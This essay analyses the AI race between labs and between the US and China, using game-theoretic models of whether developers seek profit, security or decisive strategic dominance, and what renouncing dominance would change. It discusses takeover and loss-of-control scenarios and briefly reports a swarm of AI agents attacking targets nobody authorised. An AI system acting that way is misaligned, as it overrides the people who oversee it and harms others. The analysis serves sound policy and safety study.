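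All of this assumes that labs see a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). At a risk of 25 percent, a month of delay is worth only 1.7 percent to labs in Gan's model. Any discount rate above about 7 percent a year would then keep three labs at full speed, even with no prize for finishing first. Many ordinary companies use a higher rate when deciding whether to build a factory.

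So on fairly modest assumptions, profit-seeking labs would go about as fast as real ones. This argument is weakest on whose impatience counts, because Anthropic's co-founders control most of the votes and may not discount the future as their investors do. At Gan's 3 percent, impatience and the hazard externality explain less than half of the 1.7 percent, and something else has to explain the rest. Amodei's estimate also covers more than a single takeoff, so it may not be the right number for the model.

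### Amodei's account and Karpf's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) warns that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can worsen the risks of AI. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a middle way between recklessness and leaving AI to authoritarian powers. In his account, Anthropic would push other companies to compete on safety by building carefully and still succeeding in business.

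He had come to think this was no longer enough. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators with access like an employee's at every leading company,
- limits on the pace of progress, agreed among companies in democratic countries,
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

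Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei wrote that the second might need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, reads this reliance on coordination as an admission that safety concerns conflict with commercial and geopolitical competition.

Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, agrees with Amodei about the incentives and thinks his concern is genuine. But Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that this concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf writes that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a $30 trillion market, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

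He also argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would require rivals to adopt practices it already has. He doubts the evaluators would be independent. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the people at the next desk would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, and that if the industry paid them well, they would resemble the auditors who failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He thinks bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

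Karpf is persuasive about enforcement. The share sale is weaker evidence, because a company can sell shares while slowing its research, and having more cash makes a delay easier to afford. But the sale did give Anthropic many more owners who want growth. The proposals also suit Anthropic, since a leading company has a commercial reason to want everyone's speed limited, but a leading company that was sincerely afraid would ask for the same limit.

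Karpf and Amodei both explain why Anthropic keeps going without appealing to a wish to rule. Karpf thinks market share and investors' cash are enough to explain it. Amodei's explanation includes fear of authoritarian powers, which is a defensive motive if he fears their permanent rule.

### Behaviour that could reveal the motive

If seeking profit and seeking dominance usually lead developers to make the same choices, the most informative cases are those in which a developer gives up money to gain control, or slows down to make more money.

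An investor with no interest in power could reasonably bet that Anthropic will earn back the $895 billion it has committed to spend, so the sum alone doesn't show that anyone is paying for something other than profit. If all of it fell due within ten years, Anthropic would pay about $90 billion a year. Compute and infrastructure took 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. To keep that proportion, it would need revenue of about $187 billion a year, less than three times its third-quarter rate. It would get there in about eight months if it kept growing as fast as it did that quarter, but growth is slowing, so it may take much longer.

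OpenAI's losses look worse, but between the second and third quarters its revenue grew by about 49 percent and its adjusted costs by about 24 percent. At those rates, revenue would overtake costs in roughly a year. This extrapolation from two quarters is generous, but it shows that huge losses are weak evidence of a hidden motive when revenue is growing this quickly.

Keeping the strongest model off the market gives up revenue more directly. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained in an essay the following year. By the time the essay came out, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and taken much of the consumer market. Anthropic said it generally didn't want to speed up AI progress. It gave up both money and speed, which a company racing for dominance would not do. A cynic could answer that a small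 lab without a sales force had little to lose.

A developer that sold a weaker model while using its best one to design the next generation would look more suspicious, but a company with purely commercial aims might also do this for a while. The best model may be too expensive to serve or still undergoing safety tests, and competitors can train their own systems on the answers of any model it sells. Outsiders would learn more from whether the developer released the model once those obstacles were gone. If the model had passed its tests and customers would pay well for it, keeping it private would need another explanation.

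It is harder to tell whether commercial motives alone explain the priority given to automating AI research. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In the amended filing, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Its models already write much of its code and do a growing share of its research. Someone seeking a decisive strategic advantage would want to automate AI research, but so would a company trying to cut the cost of its largest team of engineers, and the same coding skills sell well.

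Investment priorities might distinguish a company that wants revenue from one that wants dominance. The first would stop improving its research agents when another dollar spent on them earned less than a dollar spent on customers, while the second would continue. Outsiders can't see where that point is. Anthropic pays a premium for extra chips, so any chip it keeps for research is expensive, but a profit-seeking company would also pay that price if it expected the next model to bring in enough revenue.

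A developer would reveal the most about its motives by refusing a delay that would make it richer. Such delays may exist. UChicago News describes a model in which, if one firm can credibly commit to slower, safer development, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time without giving up commercial advantage. If every leading company could sign an enforceable rule on those terms and one refused, its refusal would be evidence that it wanted something besides profit.

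Nobody has yet had to answer such an offer. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but doing so didn't require them to give anything up. A company's refusal to slow down alone also reveals little. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is", a position that Lawfare quotes and broadly accepts. Even a company that turned down a binding rule might have ordinary reasons, such as doubts about enforcement, fear of a lawsuit from antitrust authorities, or unwillingness to stay behind its rivals.

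### Developers with other aims and incomes

We can also look for the effect of money by comparing developers who earn it differently. Safe Superintelligence comes closest to a lab without a market. Sutskever and two others founded it in 2024 to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and promised to keep the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and was selling nothing.

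Investors will evidently fund an attempt at superintelligence before it has any sales, though most presumably hope to profit eventually. But the total they invested was less than Anthropic spent on short-term compute in one quarter of 2026. Sutskever has argued that the gap in research is smaller than it looks, since larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Even so, the comparison suggests that founders can start a laboratory with a grand aim, but that revenue, or the expectation of it, funds most of the scale. Outsiders cannot tell how fast Safe Superintelligence is progressing, because it had released no model by the end of 2025.

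Meta, by contrast, took in about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all from advertising, so it didn't need to sell AI to anyone. It still hired researchers for extraordinary pay that year and started a superintelligence group. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Protecting its existing revenue could justify spending on that scale, because Meta could lose its whole business if people came to use AI assistants instead of social networks.

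Zuckerberg says he wants "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which he contrasted with plans to direct superintelligence centrally. But he controls a majority of Meta's votes, which gives him authority over the company's fast spending. Fear of losing users would explain the speed of that spending even if he had no wish to rule.

Chinese developers that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are the hardest to explain by an ambition to dominate. Anyone with enough chips can run such a model, so its maker gives up the exclusive control that a singleton would require. DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund financed, says its aim is AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that keeping models secret protects a company only briefly. DeepSeek has still pushed hard for better models, as have Z.ai and MiniMax, which listed their shares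 in Hong Kong in January 2026 and have investors to satisfy.

Publishing weights also has commercial uses. It attracts developers, wins over foreign customers who wouldn't send their data to China, and forces American rivals to lower their prices. The practice may not last, since a Chinese lab that took the lead might become more secretive, as Sutskever expected OpenAI to do.

Safe Superintelligence shows that a developer can enter the race without product revenue, and DeepSeek shows that one can compete hard while giving away its models. Such examples can disprove sweeping claims, but we can't use them to estimate how much faster either company would go with a different motive. The developers also differ in their access to chips, the wealth of their founders and the laws they work under, and they don't act independently. Meta may be hurrying because OpenAI is, and if OpenAI's founders acted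 out of fear of a singleton, some of Meta's speed would come from that fear too.

### Promising investors a lead nobody can close

A company's pitch to investors can sound like a plan for dominance. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on Anthropic's fundraising documents. Anthropic wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months, and thought that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It told investors that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

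The most natural reading of Anthropic's statement is that it describes market leadership. Investors like a business that competitors can't copy, and the plural "companies" suggests a small group of winners. If nobody else could catch those firms, they would be an oligopoly, but they would still be answerable to governments.

Investors also need those governments, because a share is a claim on future profits that courts enforce. Under a singleton, it would be worth whatever the ruler allowed. OpenAI warned early investors in its for-profit arm that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI, and advised them to treat their investment as something like a donation. Someone who hopes to sell shares at a profit is assuming that the world's legal order will survive the race.

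Together, the pitch's two predictions come closer to describing dominance. A company that ran much of the economy and that nobody could ever catch might become too powerful for any government to discipline. Anthropic didn't claim this in the reported passages, and whether it would happen depends on armies and laws as much as on AI models. By 2026, Anthropic was warning investors that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" in ways that might destabilise the world.

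Events since then have not supported the prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI have overtaken each other within months, and Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prediction could still come true if automated research lets the leaders widen their lead.

A pitch can speed up the race whatever its writer meant. Investors who believe a company must get ahead soon or lose its chance will fund its attempt, and rivals who read about the pitch have the same reason to hurry. In Gan's model, this belief would raise contest sensitivity even if the prize were entirely commercial.

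## Separating national security from national dominance

Governments have reasons to want advanced AI besides selling it. They can pay for data centres, buy AI for their armies, keep chips from a rival and let companies work under few rules. A president who says that his country must win the AI race might mean only that its army must not fall behind, or he might mean that it should get so far ahead that nobody could oppose it again. If everyone came to believe that AI could never bring a decisive strategic advantage, a president who feared falling behind would still support AI development, but one who hoped to end the rivalry would no longer have that reason to support it.

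### Enough to defend and enough to dominate

A state that wants security needs AI good enough to deter attacks. Its programmers must find the flaws in its power grid's software before foreign hackers do, and its drones must be able to defend against an enemy's. It can be a few months behind and still be safe, and it could accept a stable balance in which both sides had similar systems. A state that wants dominance could not accept that balance, because it wants a lead large enough to leave its rival unable to resist.

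Katzke and Futerman (2024) made a similar distinction in *The Manhattan Trap*. They wrote that most of American politics favoured a general technological advantage over China, and that the US could keep one without racing to superintelligence.

Rivals have trouble telling whether a state is seeking security or dominance. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that states are especially likely to alarm each other when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. The two are particularly hard to tell apart in AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) reports that the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month with the model's help than in all of 2025. A Chinese analyst wrote of the same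 model that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

Even a purely defensive aim can lead to dominance if a state pursues it far enough. A perfect missile shield would protect its owner from nuclear attack, but it would also let the owner attack others without fear of retaliation.

### How much the winner takes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each decide whether to race for superintelligence or pause. The winner's advantage, W, measures how much better it is to win than to come second. For each state,

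- winning safely is worth 1,
- a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W,
- a catastrophe is worth −C.

When W = 0, a state loses nothing by coming second. When W = 1, the winner takes everything, as it would with a decisive strategic advantage, and C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than total defeat.

If a racing state wins, it causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. A pausing state never causes one. If both states race or both pause, the front-runner wins with probability

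P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is technological uncertainty. If only one state races, its odds of winning rise by a factor of e^(0.15/σ). At a σ of 0.1 that is about 4.5, so a state that was level with its rival now has an 82 percent chance of winning instead of 50.

Suppose the states are level and C is 1. If W is also 1, a state can expect 0.5 if both pause and 0.57 if it races while its rival pauses, so it will race. If W is 0.5, it can expect 0.75 if both pause and only 0.66 if it races alone, because the loser does fairly well and the racer is risking more. Neither state then has a reason to break a mutual pause.

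The formulas give two thresholds for level states. When C is above 2.59W − 1, a state will pause if its rival does. When C is above 9.86W − 1, it will pause even if its rival races.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Racing is the only stable outcome | Racing and pausing are both stable | Pausing is the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | W above 0.39 | W from 0.10 to 0.39 | W below 0.10 |
| 1 | W above 0.77 | W from 0.20 to 0.77 | W below 0.20 |
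| 3 | never | W above 0.41 | W below 0.41 |
| 9 | never | never | always |

W covers hostility and ordinary military gains as well as dominance, so it would not fall to zero if people stopped believing in a decisive lead. Suppose ordinary rivalry puts W at 0.5 and the belief raises it to 1. If C is 0, the states race with or without the belief, and if C is 9, they pause either way. If C is 1, the belief rules out a mutual pause that would otherwise be possible.

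At a C of 3, both outcomes are stable whether or not the states believe the winner will take everything, but the belief raises how much they must trust each other to pause. At W = 1, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause, compared with 7 percent at W = 0.5. Two governments that only partly trusted each other could easily manage a pause in an ordinary rivalry but fail to if they held this belief.

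A lead changes each side's incentives. Suppose the front-runner would win 88 percent of the time if both paused, with W at 1 and C at 2. The front-runner then prefers to pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. If W fell to 0.5, the laggard would pause too.

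Greater uncertainty favours restraint. If σ doubles to 0.2, a state level with its rival has only a 68 percent chance of winning if it alone races, and at W = 1 the C needed for a mutual pause falls from 1.59 to 0.76. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but one of the states always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how little speed affects who wins, which is the reverse of contest sensitivity.

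The "moratorium" in the model is only a temporary pause, after which one state still builds superintelligence safely and gains the winner's advantage. Governments might find it much harder to accept a ban with no end date, especially if they were ahead. The C needed for a mutual pause also depends on the 15 percent risk. At W = 1, it rises to 2.9 if the risk is 5 percent, because racing is safer.

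### RAND's reasons for expecting acceleration

Abraham, Kavner and Moon work at RAND, an American research organisation that has studied arms races since the early Cold War. In their model, two countries choose between steady and accelerated development of AGI. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. A country that develops steadily against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Steady development by both is stable only if

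c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 10 (A), accelerating costs 2 (c), and a steady country has a 0.2 chance of beating an accelerating one (x). Accelerating against a steady rival then raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. If the loser gets 8, because it can buy or copy the technology, winning is worth only 2 more than losing, so accelerating gains 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. That is less than the cost, so neither country has a reason to accelerate first. If the loser gets only 1, because the winner will dominate it, accelerating gains 0.3 × 9, or 2.7, which is more than the cost. Each country then accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

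So far, whether countries race has depended entirely on whether they believe in a decisive lead. But Abraham and colleagues also consider what countries gain from AI before AGI arrives. These gains can keep the race going even when reaching AGI first is worth little. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. In the example where the loser gets 8, a country will still accelerate if being the only one to do so brings it more than about 0.16 extra per round in better products or weapons.

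RAND's report concludes that incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate. The model alone can't establish this because nobody has measured A, B or c, so the conclusion depends on a judgement that governments currently value coming first more than they fear the danger.

The two models also differ on how a country should respond when a rival races. In RAND's model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, a country gains no safety by holding back, so it accelerates too, however terrible the catastrophe would be. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on who wins, and a state that fears it enough will pause even if its rival does not. Their assumption seems better for an accident caused by the winning system, while RAND's is better for dangers that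 appear as soon as anyone hurries, such as a war.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman grant the racers their two main assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and put their survival first. They argue that anyone who believes this should be afraid to race.

If China saw the United States about to gain such an advantage, it would have good reason to attack American data centres or steal the research. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand what was coming, but then China wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no rival to beat. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would be too large to hide. China might also decide not to attack or steal because it expected to win, but then the race would be close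 and leave no time for safety.

A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI system it built. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to gain a decisive advantage over every other army and AI project, and it would be hardest to control during that time. If it did obey, the few people giving it orders would have the same advantage over their own country as over China, so American democracy could end even if the United States won.

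Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that both states would prefer not to race, as long as each trusted the other. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (their printed table swaps these two payoffs, which doesn't fit the game they describe). With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same.

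The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, a state would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent confident that its rival would not race. If it were 11, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that racing alone is dangerous, but they don't estimate how dangerous.

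They offer a counterexample to their own argument. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. If going ahead also carried a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of going ahead would be about 24 percent, and the government should stop. Whether racing is self-defeating therefore depends on the estimated risks.

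The danger of war is especially hard to estimate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might attack anyway if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

Katzke and Futerman's point about an ignorant rival applies only to the defensive motive. A government that wants dominance would see China's ignorance as an opportunity. Their argument could therefore persuade a frightened state to seek an agreement, but only the risk of losing control or being attacked later could persuade an ambitious one.

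### Anthropic's case for a long lead

The best reply to Katzke and Futerman doesn't assume that anyone can win outright. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic writes that the competition with China has no finish line. It wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, mostly by slowing China down. The United States would stop the smuggling of advanced chips, cut off Chinese companies' access to chips abroad, and prevent distillation, in which a company trains its model on answers from a rival's model.

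Anthropic argues that such a lead would make AI safer. When Chinese models are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and the US government hesitates to regulate them. A longer lead would relieve that pressure and give the US more influence over AI safety in China. It would also keep the most powerful systems away from the Chinese government, which already uses AI for censorship and surveillance.

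Roussel and colleagues' model partly supports this. When evenly matched states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. In the example with a strong front-runner, only the laggard races, and the chance falls to about 6 percent. But the lower risk depends on the front-runner using its lead to be careful, which is the weak point of Anthropic's plan. A company with a two-year lead over China would still have to worry about its competitors at home. American companies already had some lead over China in 2026 and used little of it to slow down.

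The plan would also look threatening to Beijing. If takeoff lasted 18 months, as in Gan's main case, a country 12 to 24 months ahead might complete most or all of it before its rival began. Anthropic may want the lead as a safety margin, but Chinese planners would have to consider what else an American government could do with it. The paper does little to reassure them. Its favourable scenario includes an "overwhelming AI advantage" that deters aggression, and its introduction refers to "the tools for AI dominance".

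Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, so it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

### What Washington does

American leaders often talk as if the AI race could be won. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", as Rendall and colleagues report. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI.

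The government's actions fit this language only loosely. It has repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip exports, even allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would decide everything would be unlikely to let its only serious rival buy the means to build one. It then tightened controls again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new curbs on AI chips around the time of Trump's November meeting with President Xi Jinping.

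Diplomacy has been just as mixed. The two leaders agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they were far apart on international rules. Yet they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One would expect ordinary rivals to behave this way, competing for an advantage while trying to avoid accidents.

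Armies get much of their benefit from AI that is far from superintelligent. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, cites reports that American forces planned operations against Iran in 2026 with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. The American military can take more than a year to approve a model for secret work. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces have bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic also expects that a government could put a new capability into use within weeks. That may be true of hacking, which depends mostly on the model, but a new targeting system also needs tested equipment and trained people.

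### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Chinese policy mostly emphasizes using AI widely. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that the government wants AI in 90 percent of the economy by 2030 and contrasts this with the American belief that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything. According to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), officials say AI has reached more than 80 percent of key industries and plan to prioritize uses such as mining and disaster response. Xinhua is the state news agency, so this figure is better evidence of what the government wants to be seen doing than of what factories have achieved.

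Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. In November, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) described Chinese lab leaders talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

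The Chinese government may also want more than it says. It has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and a government trying to catch up quietly would have good reason to talk about using AI in mines and hospitals. China's chip shortage makes its intentions harder to judge, since a country without enough computing power to race might concentrate on adoption instead. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

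China's response to the H200 is a partial test, because a government racing at full speed would take every good chip it could get. Graylin writes that China instead made its companies seek approval to buy the chips, and remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested that none had been sold when Graylin wrote. Beijing seems to have cared more about building up its own chip industry. This is evidence against a sprint to superintelligence, but a government preparing for a longer race might do the same.

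Chinese companies have behaved differently from their government. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on advanced American chips in South-East Asia. The two companies could want the chips just to compete with each other, as Graylin describes Chinese labs as rivals struggling to survive. He adds that the state can still direct them when it thinks vital national interests are at stake.

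Four days before Trump's November remarks on AI guardrails, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. The article didn't call for slowing down, and it may not reflect a change in policy. But at least some people close to the leadership have considered superintelligence, so China can't be counted on to overlook it.

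This evidence suggests that the state is pursuing wide adoption of AI and independence from American chips, while some of its companies want to build AGI. It is weaker evidence of a national race to superintelligence. The state could change course quickly if it concluded that the United States was close to a decisive lead.

### Doubts about a decisive lead

Graylin, who has worked in the technology industries of both countries for 35 years, thinks no such lead is likely. He points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and he estimates that Chinese models are two or three months behind. VandeHei puts the gap at about half a year. Graylin argues that even if the United States built superintelligence first, it would have to use the system in an all-out attack before testing it properly, or lose its advantage within weeks or months.

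He compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In his view, the United States is hunting the stag, superintelligence, alone while China collects hares. The comparison assumes that nobody can catch the stag alone, but an American company might well build superintelligence without China's help. He is more convincing when he argues that a company's lead in AI rarely lasts. That argument would fail if automated research let the leader pull away, because past gaps between models would then be a poor guide.

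The writer Dan Wang expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind American ones, so a lead would matter only if it were decisive at once. Sam Roggeveen quotes him in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* and adds that it mattered enormously who built the atomic bomb first during the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second mattered in the Cold War. A lead of a few months might therefore decide a war already under way but change little in a long rivalry.

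James Fearon makes the most detailed military case for doubt in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons keep it fairly safe from invasion. To disarm a larger nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment, without testing the plan first. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop someone from smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon therefore thinks reaching AGI first isn't worth an intensive arms race.

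Rendall and colleagues mention the possible answer that people guessing at the military limits of superintelligence may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon anticipates this kind of objection. He argues that if we may imagine any power that physics allows, we cannot plan against it, and that racing to acquire it would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own leaders with it.

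Nuclear weapons also protect a country against only some kinds of dominance. A country that nobody dares to invade could still come to depend on a rival's AI for its medicine, industry and software. This would give the rival a great deal of power, though a government with nuclear weapons could refuse at least some of the rival's demands.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that what leaders believe may matter more than what is true. A state might attack a rival's data centres because it fears an AI first strike, even if no AI could carry one out. So even if sceptics like Fearon are right about the technology, they may not calm the race unless they also convince leaders.

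### State support without the belief

If everyone accepted the sceptics' view, governments would keep most of their AI programmes. Armies would still want better drones, planning tools and defences against hackers, and China would still want robots to help with its ageing population. The United States would probably keep some chip controls too, because even a small military advantage is worth protecting. Graylin, who rejects the idea of a decisive lead, would keep controls aimed at military uses and weapons of mass destruction.

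Giving up this belief would most clearly remove the case for a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. But the United States had not adopted the Manhattan Project proposal when Katzke and Futerman wrote, and private companies pay for most of the American effort. Graylin puts their planned spending on AI infrastructure at more than $800 billion a year. The belief may influence some of those investors.

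Regulation would probably change more than spending would. If a decisive lead is possible, a government can argue that even a few months' delay might end the country's independence. If it isn't, a delay would mean lost sales, slower growth and somewhat weaker military systems for a while. The American military already takes more than a year to approve some models, so it could hardly object to a six-month delay by claiming that every month is vital. It would have a stronger case in cybersecurity, where one new model can expose thousands of flaws before anyone has fixed them.

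## Working out what happens if the aim is given up

If a developer gave up the aim of dominance, how much it slowed down would depend partly on whether its rivals gave it up too, and on whether anyone believed a promise to do so.

### One developer, or all of them

Suppose again that Gan's three labs are racing and that dominance makes up two thirds of the prize for each of them. The head of one lab then stops wanting to rule but tells nobody, so nothing changes for the other two labs. Her lab still wants customers and still ignores most of the danger it causes to others, and she may still fear that a rival will rule.

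Gan doesn't solve the model for labs that want different things, but the same formulas apply. They imply that her lab would slow down to about 3 percent research, because it would have less reason to hurry for a smaller prize and its chance of winning would shrink as it fell behind. It would finish takeoff about a year and a half after its rivals. If the rivals didn't notice, they would still finish in 18 months, so the most advanced AI would arrive no later than before. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 65 percent, only because one lab in three had become much less dangerous.

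A real company with leases to pay would probably slow down far less. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player sets the danger for everyone, so her giving up the aim would not reduce the danger while any rival was still as ambitious as she had been.

If she announces her decision, rivals may watch for her lab to slow down and may also fear it less. Gan calculates their response to the slower pace. If one lab cuts its research share to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50 percent to 35, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is only 27 percent of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three labs.

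Rivals can also respond to restraint by speeding up. When one lab slows down, each of the others has a better chance of winning the prize. A month's head start then adds more to that chance, because speed helps most when a lab's odds are close to even. But each lab also has more to lose in a catastrophe, so the extra chance matters less to it. Gan shows that rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing too if

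Π/B > N(N − 2),

and by speeding up if Π/B is smaller. With two labs, the rival always slows. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's main case, with three labs and a prize of 3B, is exactly on the line.

Giving up dominance makes the prize smaller, which can move an industry across this line. If the prize fell from 4B to 2B for all three labs, restraint by one would start to tempt the others to speed up. The effect is small, though, since with a prize of B the others' racing hurdle would rise from 4.5 percent to at most 4.6 percent.

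The labs in Gan's model don't fear each other's rule, so the value of reassurance has to be estimated with the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the earlier example, two laboratories that feared each other's rule had an enmity of 1 and a 75 percent risk of disaster. Suppose the first convinces the second that it doesn't want to rule, and the second's enmity falls to 0.4. In the model's solution for unequal enmities, the second laboratory raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.43. The first is still afraid, but it raises its own safety to 0.37 because it can now win without skipping as many precautions. The risk falls to 61 percent. If each convinced the other, it would fall to 38 percent.

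If all three of Gan's labs give up dominance but keep competing for customers, takeoff lengthens by about 11 months, as in the earlier split-prize example. They could not slow down much more through mutual promises alone, because each lab would gain by breaking its promise. At the pace a common rule would set, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent to them, while their hurdle is still 4.5 percent.

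In the final case, all three labs give up the aim of dominance and inspectors hold them to a common rule. The labs keep their commercial motives but can't act on them by speeding up. Takeoff then lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. Both figures would be the same if the labs still wanted dominance.

Giving up dominance does weaken the temptation to cheat. A lab that secretly gained a six-month head start would raise its chance of winning from 33 to 44 percent. Before counting the extra danger, this would raise the lab's expected payoff by 16 percent if the prize is 3B, but by 8 percent if the prize is only B.

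| Who gives up dominance | Motives that remain | How rivals respond | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All | – | 75% |
| One lab, privately | Its commercial motives and fear of rivals | They carry on until they notice it slowing | about 65% |
| One lab, publicly | The same | They slow slightly, and more if they had feared it and now believe it | about 64%, without the effect of reassurance |
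| All three | Commercial motives | All slow down | 49% |
| All three, under a verified common rule | Commercial motives, with less to gain by cheating | The rule binds them | 6% |

### Why a rival might not believe it

A founder who wanted to rule would have good reason to deny it, since the denial might persuade others to relax. Suppose rivals think there is a one-in-five chance that he wants to rule. If ambitious and unambitious founders would all make the same promise, hearing it gives rivals no reason to change that estimate. Now suppose that nine tenths of unambitious founders would accept some burdensome restriction, such as letting outsiders control access to the model's weights, but only three tenths of ambitious ones would. A founder who accepts it then has only about an 8 percent chance of being ambitious.

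Even a sincere promise to give up the aim might not reassure anyone, because a company can build a lead for profit and later use it for something else. It might finish first in order to sell software, then get a new chief executive or hand its system to a government at war. Cautious rivals will plan for what the leader could do as well as for what it intends.

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei comes close to publicly renouncing the aim of building a singleton. He writes that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in the practice.

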